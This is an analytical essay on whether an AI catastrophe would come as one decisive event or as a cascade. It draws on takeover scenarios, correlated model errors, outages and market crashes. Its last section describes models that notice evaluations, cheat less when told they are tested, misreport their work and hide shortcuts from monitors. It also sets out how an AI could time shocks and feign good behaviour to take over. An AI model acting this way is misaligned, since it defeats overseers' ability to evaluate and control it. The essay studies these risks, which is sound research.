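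*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates more of the questions. Its entry for gradual loss of control rates the risk on seven dimensions, which include whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent or several cause it, but not speed or reversibility. The entry defines the risk in Kasirzadeh's terms, with a critical event at the end, but illustrates it with a story that needs no such event, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live.

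Jedlička argues that gradual paths to catastrophe may branch, reverse or shift abruptly, so a slow start is weak evidence that the rest will be slow.

Reversibility is the hardest of the five to assign a date to. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the day that matters is when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, which could be years before any visible takeover. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the point where we failed", which fits Kokotajlo's date better than the day of an attack. But a point of no return depends on what people can still do. A ship drifting towards rocks with a dead engine reaches that point later if a tug is nearby than if the crew has only an anchor. A catastrophe can have several such points, one for each remedy, and none of them has to coincide with a memorable event.

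### How many events was September 11?

Lawyers spent five years disputing whether the attack on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 was one occurrence or two. Two aircraft hit the two main towers about seventeen minutes apart, as part of one coordinated attack (Derrington, *Occurrences*). According to Business Insurance's *Federal appeals court upholds WTC verdicts* (2006), the leaseholder, Silverstein Properties, argued that there were two occurrences, which would entitle it to two payments of up to $3.55 billion each.

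One jury found a single occurrence under the form that Swiss Re and several other insurers had used. Another jury found two under a different form, which nine insurers had relied on while negotiating their final terms. An appeals court upheld both verdicts because the forms "were designed with different interests in mind" (Insurance Journal, 2006). Silverstein became entitled to about $4.6 billion, more than the payout for one occurrence but much less than for two.

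Philosophers haven't agreed on a way to count events either. One example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events*, is whether Brutus's stabbing Caesar and his killing Caesar were one event or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) gives two of the main answers for a similar pair, Caesar's death and his violent death. Donald Davidson counts these as one event under two descriptions. Jaegwon Kim counts them as two, because he defines an event as an object's having a property at a time, and dying and dying violently are different properties.

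The same entry makes another distinction that is more useful here, between climbing a mountain, which takes time and may end at the summit, and reaching the top, which is instantaneous. Someone who asks whether an ascent was sudden has to say which they mean. Likewise, a society's collapse may have an exact date even if the process that led to it took thirty years, and the date alone is no evidence that the last step was bigger than the others.

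The appeals court's reasoning applies outside insurance. The number of events depends on why someone is counting. Insurers count events to determine a payment. People worried about AI catastrophe mainly want to know how to prevent it, so a useful way of counting should separate cases that different measures would have prevented.

### Three tests

Barber's published definition gives no procedure for doing this, and neither does Kasirzadeh's. Three questions, which come from neither of them, can serve as practical tests:

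1. Would the last event alone have overwhelmed a healthy system?
2. Without it, would another soon have done the same?
3. Would the same events, spaced further apart, have been survivable?

Here, a healthy system is the same system with its normal reserves, and "soon" means before the weakened system could have recovered. Suppose recovery takes five years, and shocks big enough to bring down the weakened system arrive at random, once every two years on average. The chance that at least one more arrives before the system recovers is 1 − e^(−5/2), or about 92%, so preventing any particular shock would probably not save the system. If only a once-in-a-century shock would be big enough, the chance is about 5%, and preventing the one that was coming would probably have saved the system.

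A yes to the third test means that the shocks came faster than the system could recover. A no could mean that one event was enough, which the first test would already have shown, or that the losses are permanent. For example, if a reserve of 100 doesn't refill, five losses of 20 will exhaust it whether they take a week or a century.

A typical wild card gets a yes on the first test and a no on the other two. A cascading discontinuity set gets a no on the first by definition and usually a yes on the other two, though Barber's conditions don't require a yes on those.

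The outbreak of the First World War shows how hard the tests can be to answer. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb student shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. An anarchist had killed Austria's empress in 1898 without starting a war, so the answer to the first test is probably no. On the second, historians still disagree about whether another crisis would soon have led to the same war. On the third, longer gaps between the Balkan crises after 1908 might have let governments calm down, or each crisis might have left them more determined not to back down again, however long the gap. There is even less evidence about a future catastrophe, and anyone describing one assumes many of the answers, but the tests at least make those assumptions explicit.

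### A takeover through small grants of access

Suppose companies and public agencies give AI agents access a little at a time. They first let the agents read email, then run code, then pay suppliers and hire contractors. Each new permission saves money, and for years nothing goes wrong. Then the agents use all their access at once to take control.

In a society that had granted none of this, the same attempt would probably fail, because the agents would have few ways to act. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, since they expect a superintelligence to get whatever access it needs. The result of the first test therefore depends on how much an AI relies on what people choose to give it.

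On the second test, stopping one attempt would leave the permissions in place for the next model with similar aims. A failed attempt might frighten people into withdrawing the permissions, but only if it was public and they still could. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Paul Christiano imagined people delegating work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, "the ship has sailed", because people would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement.

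Granting permissions more slowly doesn't help by itself, because each permission stays in force until someone revokes it. Ten permissions granted over thirty years are as useful to a hostile AI as ten granted over three. The extra time helps only if people use it to review the permissions and revoke some. Otherwise, the point of no return could be an ordinary permission that nobody considered carefully.

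If the AI asked for each permission with a takeover in mind, the series of requests was one plan, and Barber's definition excludes it. If nobody had a takeover in mind until a later model found the access already there, the case fits the definition reasonably well. Even the takeover attempt then counts as smaller than a wild card, because a society that had not granted the access would have survived it.

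### "What failure looks like"

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* is a harder case because it describes two catastrophes, one of which can turn into the other. He doubted that catastrophe would fit the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, though he thought very fast progress would bring events closer to it.

In the first part, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than reducing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. Under enough pressure, improving the measures no longer gives people what they wanted. Police forces keep complaints down by hiding their failures, and companies profit by manipulating customers. People correct this for a while with better measures and ad hoc rules. Eventually the corrections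 become too complex for human reasoning, so people hand the job to systems that also pursue measurable goals. People get richer for a time, and countries that slow down fall behind. There may be no "discrete point" at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The first two tests can't be applied because there is no last event. The third gives only a partial answer. Slower change would give people more time to fix the measures while they still can, and Christiano thinks the problem is worse when progress is fast, but he is still frightened even if the change takes several years. This part does not fit Barber's definition, which requires distinct events.

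In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training may not remove them, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They make themselves useful for as long as doing so serves that goal. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company disappears with the money. At some point society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well. Christiano expects this unrecoverable failure to come during a period of vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A local shock causes a few systems to fail, which puts others in conditions unlike those of their training. Those systems fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes.

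Societies have often survived shocks like the one that sets off this collapse, so the shock fails the first test. The answer to the second is yes, because Christiano expects the collapse to come at the first bad moment after recovery has become impossible. If people prevented that shock, the next one would probably cause the collapse instead.

The third test gives different answers for two parts of the story. If the failures came months apart, people could repair one system before the next broke down, but the influence-seeking systems would remain. For Christiano, the main difference from an ordinary accident is that people probably could not get rid of those systems afterwards.

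Of all these cases, this chain of failures fits Barber's definition best. The events are numerous, related and individually small, and nobody needs to have planned the series. Some of the systems act deliberately, as the marchers in Leipzig did in 1989, but that doesn't rule out a cascade. It is also partly a common-cause failure, because the same change in incentives affects many systems at once. Christiano notes that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, so a collapse with a long history could still surprise almost everyone.

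He also describes a version without destruction, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that it has no effect. That is only the day they discover that they have lost power. If they had not given the order then, they would have been just as powerless and would have found out later.

### A pandemic and weakened institutions

Suppose Kasirzadeh's scenario ended with a pandemic instead of a cyberattack. Years of disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment weaken governments and health services, and then someone uses AI to make and release a dangerous virus.

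The answer to the first test depends here on how severe the virus is. Suppose healthy institutions can cope with a severity of up to 100, and weakened ones with up to 60. A virus of severity 150 overwhelms both, so it is a wild card and the history makes no difference. One of severity 80 overwhelms only the weakened institutions. If every severity from 0 to 200 is equally likely, weakened institutions fail 70% of the time and healthy ones 50%. Two in seven of the weakened institutions' collapses would be due to the earlier damage, and the rest would have happened anyway.

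Whether another virus would soon have done the same depends mostly on how many people could make one. If it took a rare expert, catching that person might have been enough to prevent another, but if AI had made the work easy, somebody else might well have tried before the institutions recovered. Spacing the shocks out would help against a virus of severity 80 if governments used the time to rebuild, but not against one of severity 150.

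The case therefore fits Barber's definition only in the middle range, where the attacker planned the release but nobody planned the series of events that made it fatal. Even then, the scenario falls short of an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human populations are spread out and live in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to show why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Weak institutions explain why the response fails, but not why nobody would survive.

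### Disempowerment with no failure

Gradual disempowerment does not require any failures, so there is no last shock to remove and no shocks to space out. Slower change would help only if people used the extra time to keep or regain some control.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation to AI is not permanent disempowerment by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment when none of these would realistically work any more. The last of them might fail on a particular day, but that day would look like a step in a process rather than an accident.

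This case does not fit Barber's definition, because nothing overwhelms the system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the process is difficult to prevent at its source, because it starts with AI that is good at many tasks, and most people want such AI. Most of the work therefore has to come later, in managing how society uses AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

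| Case | Last event enough alone? | Would another soon do it? | Survivable if spaced out? | Fits Barber? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover through grants of access | Probably not | Probably | Only if people withdraw access | Only if no one planned the series |
| *What failure looks like*, part one | No last event | Does not apply | Perhaps, if change is slower | No |
| *What failure looks like*, part two | No | Yes | The breakdowns, but perhaps not the systems behind them | Yes |
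| AI-aided pandemic | Depends on the virus | Depends on how many could make one | Yes, if the virus is moderate | Only if healthy institutions would have coped |
| Gradual disempowerment | No last event | Does not apply | Only if people use the time | No |

### Is it only a matter of description?

A sceptic could reply that whether a catastrophe counts as a single event or a cascade depends on how finely someone describes it. Anyone can call Christiano's chain of failures one event, "the collapse", or divide a takeover into many small actions. If so, the decisive and accumulative hypotheses would be two descriptions of the same thing, and people could stop arguing about which is right.

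That conclusion is correct for some disputes. The number of occurrences on September 11 made a difference of billions of dollars, but the parties could agree on everything that had happened and on what would have stopped it. Similarly, philosophers disagree about whether Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar were one event or two, but either way a good bodyguard might have saved Caesar, who had dismissed his.

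The two readings of an AI catastrophe imply different things about what would have happened without the initial shock. Suppose a cyberattack sets off Christiano's chain of failures. Calling the attack the catastrophe implies that people would have been safe without it. Calling it only the trigger implies that another shock would soon have had the same result, and that people needed to reduce their dependence on automation or remove the influence-seeking systems. At most one of these readings is right, and calling the whole sequence a single event doesn't change which.

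An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on telling a single event from a cascade. Suppose four independent kinds of shock each have a 1 in 5 chance of bringing down a weakened society in a given year. The chance of collapse that year is 59%. Eliminating one kind of shock lowers it only to 49%. Rebuilding the society's reserves, so that each of the four kinds has a 1 in 25 chance, lowers it to 15%. If the danger is instead one AI that could overpower even a healthy society, rebuilding reserves would not help, but stopping that AI would remove the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more general point that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway but may leave others open.

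The sceptic is right about some cases in between. With a virus of severity 80, either catching the attacker or restoring the institutions would have prevented the collapse, so both readings are true but incomplete. People can reasonably disagree about which remedy would have been cheaper or more reliable, but there is no further fact about whether the pandemic was one event or the last of many. The first test also depends on what counts as healthy. If governments have been short of money and trust for forty years, the virus will look like a wild card to someone who considers that their normal condition, and like the last of many failures to someone who considers it damage.

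## Evidence that AI failures spread or happen together

In Christiano's chain of failures, AI systems fail together or cause one another to fail. Both already happen on a small scale. Different models often give the same wrong answer, agents pick up errors from other agents, and in 2024 a fault in one company's software disrupted hospitals and airlines on the same day. None of these cases came close to overwhelming a society, so they are mainly useful for judging how strongly the failures were linked and what broke those links.

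### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Checking one AI model's answers against another's relies on the two making different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with data from two public leaderboards. On one, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, models will become worse checks on one another as they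 improve.

Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and a model that gets it wrong has a 75% chance of choosing the most tempting one and a 12.5% chance of choosing each of the others. Two unrelated models would then agree on 59% of their joint errors, almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found on the second leaderboard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts for how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. This adjustment helps in deciding whether two models are alike, but it matters less to someone who wants a second opinion, because they get the same wrong answer twice whatever the reason.

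Taking a vote among models helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer, but the vote still got some of these questions wrong.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of numbers. If the errors of N estimators have an average correlation of r, together they are worth

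N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent estimators. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between small models that estimated unknown quantities. Thirty of them were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further models could raise that above 1.7.

Knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to work out how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors in every pair look independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured joint failure directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to every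 pair of models predicted 2.3%.

The result rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look like a joint failure. If eight of the 17 had faulty keys, the rate would fall to 2.7%, close to the prediction. Such errors are plausible because the pool included models that were very good at mathematics, and Chen had already had to replace a grading program that scored one model 26 percentage points too low. Chen also found a joint failure rate of 7.9% on programming tasks, which a computer grades by running the code.

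Forecasts are closer to the decisions that governments and firms make. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is evidence that they share a bias. The correlation between their errors is weak evidence of this. It averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research, but Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew nothing and guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would have errors with a correlation of 0.96 if half the events happened.

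Some mixtures of models do share fewer errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. A developer who uses AI to monitor AI might therefore gain more from adding a weaker but different model than another leading one. However, the open-weight judges were less accurate on that test, which offsets some of the gain.

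Shared errors are a common-cause failure, and most of them don't cause further failures. If 15 models misread the same point of Colombian law, people who ask about it get bad advice, but nothing else breaks. Shared errors would be far more dangerous if many systems faced the same unusual situation at once, as they might in a financial shock or a cyberattack.

### Many institutions, one model

Institutions that use the same model share its errors. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reported that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies, and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies, used the same résumé-screening service. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed, with a theoretical model of two competing firms, that sharing an algorithm can be harmful even without a shock. Each firm gains by replacing its own judgement with a more accurate shared algorithm, but together they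 can make worse hires because the second firm no longer judges candidates independently.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all firms use the same model to fill the same kind of job, three quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% would get none. With 20 different language models, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with one model but far more than with random choice. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

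Sharing a model also had benefits in the same simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get a job they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the best-rated applicants had several offers to choose from. Firms did best with the latest model from each company because those models were more accurate than a random selection, even though they were also more alike.

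Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone is rejected everywhere. They also warn against a quick analogy with agriculture, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. An earlier experiment by Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, partly supports their caution. Sharing training data reliably made the same people lose out repeatedly, but the effect of sharing a large general-purpose model depended on how each user adapted it, so two institutions that build on the same model will not necessarily fail together.

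Hiring is a poor guide to collapse because the jobs still get filled and the economy's coping capacity is much the same afterwards. A better test would be banks or grid operators that all act on the same bad advice within an hour, but there is no comparable study of those.

### Errors that pass between agents

AI agents increasingly work from what other agents have written, so one agent can build on another's error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies the risks that appear or get worse when AI systems interact. It argues that researchers have neglected these risks, partly because making even a single system safe is far from solved. A classification can't show how often such failures happen, and the best evidence on that so far comes from experiments on groups of agents.

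*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a false belief can spread through a group of agents. One agent treats another's unverified statement as a premise, and others repeat it, which looks like confirmation. The statement is then stored in shared memory, and later agents retrieve it as fact. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts this as a failure of the whole group only if adoption of the falsehood passes a threshold and stays above it for several consecutive rounds, which excludes groups that are briefly misled and then correct themselves. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) planted errors in chains of agents and tracked whether the errors grew, faded or were corrected.

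How far an error spreads can depend as much on who reads whose work as on how careful each agent is. Suppose four agents read each agent's output, and each of them accepts an error in it 20% of the time. Each error then causes 0.8 further errors on average, and the expected total is five affected agents, including the first. If ten agents read each output and still accept errors 20% of the time, each error causes two more on average and may spread through most of the group.

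If ten agents make an error because they read the same false entry in a shared memory, that is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. Deleting the entry protects agents that have not read it yet but does not undo what others have already done based on it. Similarity between models probably makes both kinds of spread easier, because an agent is less likely to notice a mistake in another agent's work if it would have made the same one.

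Experiments that plant an error can measure its effects but not how often such errors occur in ordinary use. They may also overstate the danger, because agents in ordinary use get evidence from outside the group. A program that does not run or a payment the bank rejects will contradict a false belief however many agents hold it. People can also end the task. The experiments involve groups working on a shared task, and are far from showing that a falsehood could spread through the agents of a whole economy.

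Errors can also pass from AI to people. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but Spiro found no clear influence after accounting for both moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from just before the launch with the first ones made after January 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. Metaculus forecasters are also much better than the models, so they have little reason to copy them.

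### Three outages on one morning

On 3 September 2026 Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had outages that overlapped for roughly half an hour. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic recorded errors from about 13:23 UTC and Grok's status page listed them from 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error began to lock some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex at 14:43. OpenAI had a fix in place by 15:17, though more errors followed. Claude recovered by 16:16, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

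The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to use more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The price of the wider arrangement is $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026). After the outage, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that its Memphis centre had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceXAI did not name those partners, and Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure problem. Competing companies can depend on the same data centre, and a customer who paid for both services as a precaution might not know it.

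ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, possibly as the next step in a cascade. ITPro reports that users on X suggested people who had lost Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, an outage can spread between providers that share no equipment, because people use each provider as a backup for the others and none has enough spare capacity for everyone. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and no public evidence confirms the overload theory. CircleID notes that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time.

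Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Over those 16,000 hours, disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and one day totaled 838 hours at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI, a little over 5% of the time each. If these disruptions were independent, they would overlap for about 46 hours, so coincidence could explain a joint outage of those two. The six other non-Chinese model providers, including the maker of Grok, averaged 96 hours each. If a third provider at that rate also failed independently, all three would be down together for only about 17 minutes in 22 months. Pure coincidence therefore looks unlikely for a three-way outage, but it remains possible, since outages probably cluster at busy times of day, when demand is highest and engineers are making changes.

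Of the reports in Wu's registry that stated a cause, 27% attributed the outage to a cloud provider that the AI company depended on, 20% to a change in software or settings, and 19% to too much demand. These figures leave out most outages, because 95% of the providers' reports gave no cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which used Microsoft's internal records, also found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in the company's language-model services.

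Wu then measured how AI outages affect automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose records show both when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to 67% of its usual level, with a plausible range from 49% to 92%. It was 66% two days later and 123% the day after that, as traders apparently caught up on delayed work, though the rebound could be chance. Trading by existing programs hardly changed. During outages at any of the 17 model providers in the registry, one common type of trade ran at 99% of its normal rate.

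The traders used AI to write their programs but not to run them, because a language model takes seconds to answer and the programs must act in milliseconds. The finished programs could therefore keep trading through the outage, though an outage of several weeks would test them more severely. A hospital or call centre that uses a model to handle each case as it arrives has no such programs to rely on, and must fall back on staff who still know how to do the work. Wu's results therefore can't be extended to these organisations. Another limitation is that the blockchain doesn't record which traders use AI.

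### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The largest recent common-cause failure in computing began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. No language model was involved. The update was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and CrowdStrike had relied on tests from the previous March when releasing it. About 8.5 million machines crashed. Hospitals cancelled operations, airlines grounded planes, and some American emergency call centres were down for hours, according to Communications of the ACM.

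Withdrawing the update stopped new crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to fix each one by hand and were still working four days later, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the failure. Repairs took nearly 200 times as long as the fault had been in circulation.

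The crashes were not a cascade, because one crashed computer did not crash the next. But in some organisations they set off a second failure of a different kind. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other American airlines recovered much sooner. Delta's computers were working again, but the system that assigned crews could not keep up with the number of changes, and pilots and planes remained in the wrong places. This is close to Rudolph and Repenning's model, in which a backlog persists after the shock has passed.

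Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* estimates that the faulty update reached only about 1% of Windows machines. These included many that hospitals and airlines could not do without. The disruption did not become a catastrophe because the other 99% still worked, and technicians had the phones, power and computers they needed to look up what to do. A shared fault in the systems people need for repairs would be much harder to recover from, even if it affected fewer machines.

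### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of machines reacting to one another comes from automated markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the two American market regulators, published a reconstruction that September.

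Share prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

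This created a feedback loop. The fund's program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, so if traders doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, the program sold twice as fast. Meanwhile, other firms' systems stopped trading automatically because prices were moving so sharply. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers when they were most needed, so the market's capacity to absorb sales fell as the flash crash cascaded. Buy orders for the futures fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

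At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise, and by about three o'clock most shares were back near their earlier prices. Such a short pause could work because investors still had their money and had only stopped offering it. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, a remedy not available for a blackout or an epidemic.

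Later work complicated the official account. American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. A 2017 study of the trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and behaved much as they did on other days. If so, behaviour that is harmless in a calm market can make a crash worse without any program malfunctioning.

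Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. On 24 August 2015 these pauses took effect nearly 1,300 times, mostly for funds that hold many shares. Traders could not work out what these funds were worth while trading in the funds or their holdings kept stopping, so pauses meant to prevent a cascade added to the confusion in another market fall. Both events were over within hours, markets recovered, and neither came close to threatening the wider economy.

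### What incident counts can show

Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, using the AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies heavily on news reports. Reported harm probably did increase, but the count is poor evidence that AI became more dangerous to use, because the number of reports also depends on how many people use AI and how interested journalists are. If use had tripled over the same year, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half.

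Counts also depend on what someone treats as one incident. Wu merged 8,189 reports into 5,868 outages. The Chinese company Moonshot had opened 35 separate reports for a single outage on 10 July 2026. After the merging, Anthropic had 303 disruptions of the kind that matter to developers and OpenAI had 175, but OpenAI's lasted longer in total, so which company seems less reliable depends on whether one compares the number of disruptions or their total length. The same problem arises with California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents. These would be 80 separate warnings if they had different causes, but a single uncorrected fault if they all came from one recurring behavior in one model.

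To tell whether AI failures are becoming more closely linked, researchers would need to know when each failure began and ended and what the affected systems shared. Wu's registry records those times, so researchers could apply the shuffling test that Dobson and colleagues used on power-line outages. News reports of biased decisions or bad medical advice seldom include times precise enough for this test.

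Counting small incidents can't establish how likely a very large one is. In the roughly four years since ChatGPT brought language models into wide use, no cascade of AI failures has killed thousands of people. If such a cascade had a 20% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 41% chance of four years without one. The record is therefore consistent with either a serious or a negligible risk, and most of it comes from systems with far less autonomy than today's.

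## Where the comparison with cascading discontinuity sets fails

Barber wrote for people who run firms and public bodies, and his idea works best under five assumptions that usually hold for them. Nobody times a firm's mishaps to coincide. The people who repair the damage did not cause it, and when a firm fails, the world around it carries on. Small setbacks weaken the firm, and it fails only if something goes wrong. AI could make all five assumptions false, although some were never quite true of firms either.

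### An AI could choose its moment

Unplanned events coincide only by chance or because they are linked. Suppose five unconnected shocks, each big enough to use up a fifth of a system's reserve, fall at random over twenty weeks. The chance that all five land in the same week is 1 in 160,000. An AI that caused the shocks on purpose could make them all land in the week when the reserve was lowest. It could also behave well beforehand, as in the takeover argument, so that people saw none of the early signs that Barber thought would let them anticipate a discontinuity.

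To do this, an AI would need some idea of when people were checking it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

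The 96% figure is less alarming than it sounds. If a model raises the possibility of a test just as often during real work, it can't use that suspicion to choose when to behave differently. The risk depends on whether the model can distinguish tests from real work and changes its behavior as a result.

There is some evidence that it might. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. In some other tests, an automatic grader flagged cheating that peralice at first took for grading errors, because Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded honest, but the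 numbers it reported differed from those in its code. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The model may also have inferred from the added line what people wanted from it, so the drop does not prove that it behaved better because it thought it was being watched.

Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it thought it was being tested.

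A hypothetical example shows why an evaluator might refuse. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.4% of them. In real work, where it never suspects a test, it will misbehave 10% of the time, which is 25 times as often.

Early signs can also disappear without any AI planning it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During the run, words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The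 share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features fairly track the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, of which 112 were silent, there were 1,260 at the end, of which about 459 were silent. Silent cheating had roughly quadrupled, but anyone judging by what the model wrote would have thought cheating was declining. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer under this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

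This supports Barber's argument more than it weakens it. Nobody at Google meant to hide the shortcuts, and the model didn't need a plan to hide them, so a series of failures can be unplanned even if its early signs disappear.

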